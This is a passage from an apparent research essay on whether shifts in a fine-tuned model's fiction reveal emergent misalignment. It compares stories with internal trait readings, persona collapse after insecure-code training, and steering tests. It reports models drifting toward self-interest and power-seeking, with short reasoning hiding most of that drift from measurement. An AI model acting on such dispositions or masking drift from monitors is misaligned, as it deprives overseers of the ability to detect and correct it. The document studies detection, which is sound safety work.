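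A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at 75% harmful, self-interest drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Kaplan found no sign that the model was planning to misbehave and then covering it up, since its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, though less than real reasoning did. A possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first.

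The readings came from the prompt, before the model did any reasoning, so they measure what the model learned and don't predict its final answer. Similarly, if a model plans a story before writing it, the planning might restore its original habits, and the story would show no drift even though the activations had shifted.

Kaplan also found that harmless training changes the readings. The power-seeking reading for the copy of Qwen trained only on correct medical advice differed from the unmodified model's by about twice the further shift that harmful advice caused, but the copy's answers about self-interest were no less aligned. Nghiem and colleagues saw something similar when they trained matched copies on dangerous and sensible advice about extreme sports. The sensible advice produced 72% as much internal drift as the dangerous advice in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen, but almost no misaligned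 answers.

The readings are therefore sensitive but not specific. Kaplan could subtract the effect of ordinary fine-tuning because a matched model trained on good advice was available. A developer comparing two releases has no such matched model for the new version. The best substitute may be to fine-tune the old version several times on harmless data, with different random seeds, and see how far each reading moves. A shift in the new version would need to stand out from those changes. Varying only the neutral prompts would make the readings look too precise. In Kaplan's tests, changing the prompts moved the readings by 1% to 3%, while changing the training seed moved some by about 20%.

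### Persona-model collapse and the variety of characters

Harmful training might change the assistant while leaving the model's other characters unchanged. Under Anthropic's persona selection model, a pretrained model is like an author who has to work out the beliefs and desires of every character in a story, and the assistant is one such character that post-training selects and refines. If harmful training only selected a darker character as the assistant, the model might still write other characters as well as before, and its stories would then be a poor way to detect the change.

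In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that a model's ability to play characters can itself deteriorate. They fine-tuned four large models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, on either insecure or secure code. Each model then played 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 moral questions ten times as each person, on a scale from 0 to 5.

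After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. A measure of how consistently the same character answered the same question also fell, by an average of 75% across the four models. It fell by 60% even after training on secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. A general failure to follow instructions is unlikely to explain these results, because GPT-4o still performed perfectly on a simple task with the same answer format.

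Costa and Vicente looked for an internal counterpart in Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated how many directions the differences between characters effectively use:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where PR stands for participation ratio and each λ is the variance along one direction. If two directions each have a variance of 4, PR is 64 / 32 = 2. If the variances are 7 and 1, PR is 64 / 50 = 1.28, because one direction now accounts for most of the differences.

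At the final layer, insecure training lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure training did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point. This is modest evidence because there was only one training run of each kind, and the behavioural results are stronger.

The theory predicts that characters in fiction will become coarser, but not necessarily more alike. In the questionnaires, the differences between characters' average answers grew by 70% on average. Suppose four apprentices score 2, 3, 3 and 4 for obedience in the old version's stories, and 1, 1, 5 and 5 in the new version's. The average is still 3 and the spread is larger, but the moderately obedient apprentices have disappeared. A developer who checked only for a narrower range of characters would miss this change.

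Part of this prediction is that more protagonists should be simple, stylised or incoherent, which the developer could test with the categories Brei and colleagues use to classify protagonists. To test consistency, the developer could request ten stories about each of 100 described characters and compare how each character behaves across its ten stories. The developer would also need to compare against a copy of the model with harmless fine-tuning, because secure code alone changed the answers considerably. The effect may not carry over to stories, because Costa and Vicente's models chose numbers on a scale, and writing a whole story gives a model far more room to develop a character.

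### What a direct comparison could show

No published study seems to compare changes in story features with changes in internal trait readings on the same versions of a model. The closest is *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which had Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B write stories and explanations. A judge rated each text for the agency of its characters, its events and its world. Internal features associated with each of these correlated with the matching ratings at 0.82 to 0.89.

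That is good evidence that activations track what a text contains, but it isn't evidence about the writer's dispositions. The features also weren't very specific. In Llama, the event features correlated with the agency ratings at 0.82, the same as the agency features. If the calculation pooled stories with explanations, some of the correlation would come from the difference between the two kinds of text.

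A direct comparison would start with an unmodified model and several fine-tuned copies, some trained on harmful data and some on harmless data, none of it fiction. Each copy would write several thousand stories and process a separate set of neutral prompts. For stories, a shift counts if it is larger than a null test would produce. For activations, it should also be larger than harmless fine-tuning produces. Each copy then has one of four results:

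| Result | What it would suggest | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both shift | The disposition changed, and fiction reflects it | Training changed the disposition and the prose separately |
| Neither shifts | Any change is too small for these measures | The prompts and the trait directions both miss what changed |
| Only the stories shift | The model's writing habits changed | The disposition changed in a way that the chosen directions don't capture |
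| Only the activations shift | The disposition changed, but fiction doesn't show it | The reading responded to some other effect of training |

The first result is the most encouraging for the method, but it could easily be a coincidence, because almost any two quantities that grow with the amount of harmful training will correlate. For example, if harmful medical advice is also terser than good advice, increasing its share might raise the power-seeking reading and make the stories shorter and more abrupt, even if the two changes are unconnected. Training copies on terse but harmless advice would reveal such a coincidence. Changing one trait at a time, as in the earlier test of accepting correction and flattery, would also help.

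If the stories shift but the internal activations don't, the developer has probably found a change in style, at least when the story feature is one such as pacing or vocabulary. The later OLMo checkpoints, which write flatter fiction, would be a good case to examine because anyone can download them and measure their activations. If their characters became less angry but no relevant measurement changed, that would favour the explanation that OLMo learned a calmer way of writing.

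If only the activations shift, the next step is to ask direct questions with reasoning switched off. In Kaplan's experiment, this revealed drift that did not show in the ordinary answers. If the answers given without reasoning have also changed, the stories failed to detect a real drift. If they haven't, the internal reading may be a false alarm like the one after training on correct medical advice. If neither measure shifts, the developer should still report the smallest drift that each could have detected.

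Steering would be a stronger test than any of these comparisons because it changes the internal state directly. The developer could add the corrigibility direction while the old version writes one set of workshop stories, subtract it for a second set, and count how often apprentices accept correction in each. If the rate doesn't change even though steering clearly changes how the model responds to real correction, that story feature is a poor measure of the disposition. If the rate does change, the developer must still rule out that the direction represents obedience as a topic and makes the model write about obedient people. One check is to steer with a direction derived from texts about obedient people and see whether it changes the stories just as much without changing the model's own conduct.
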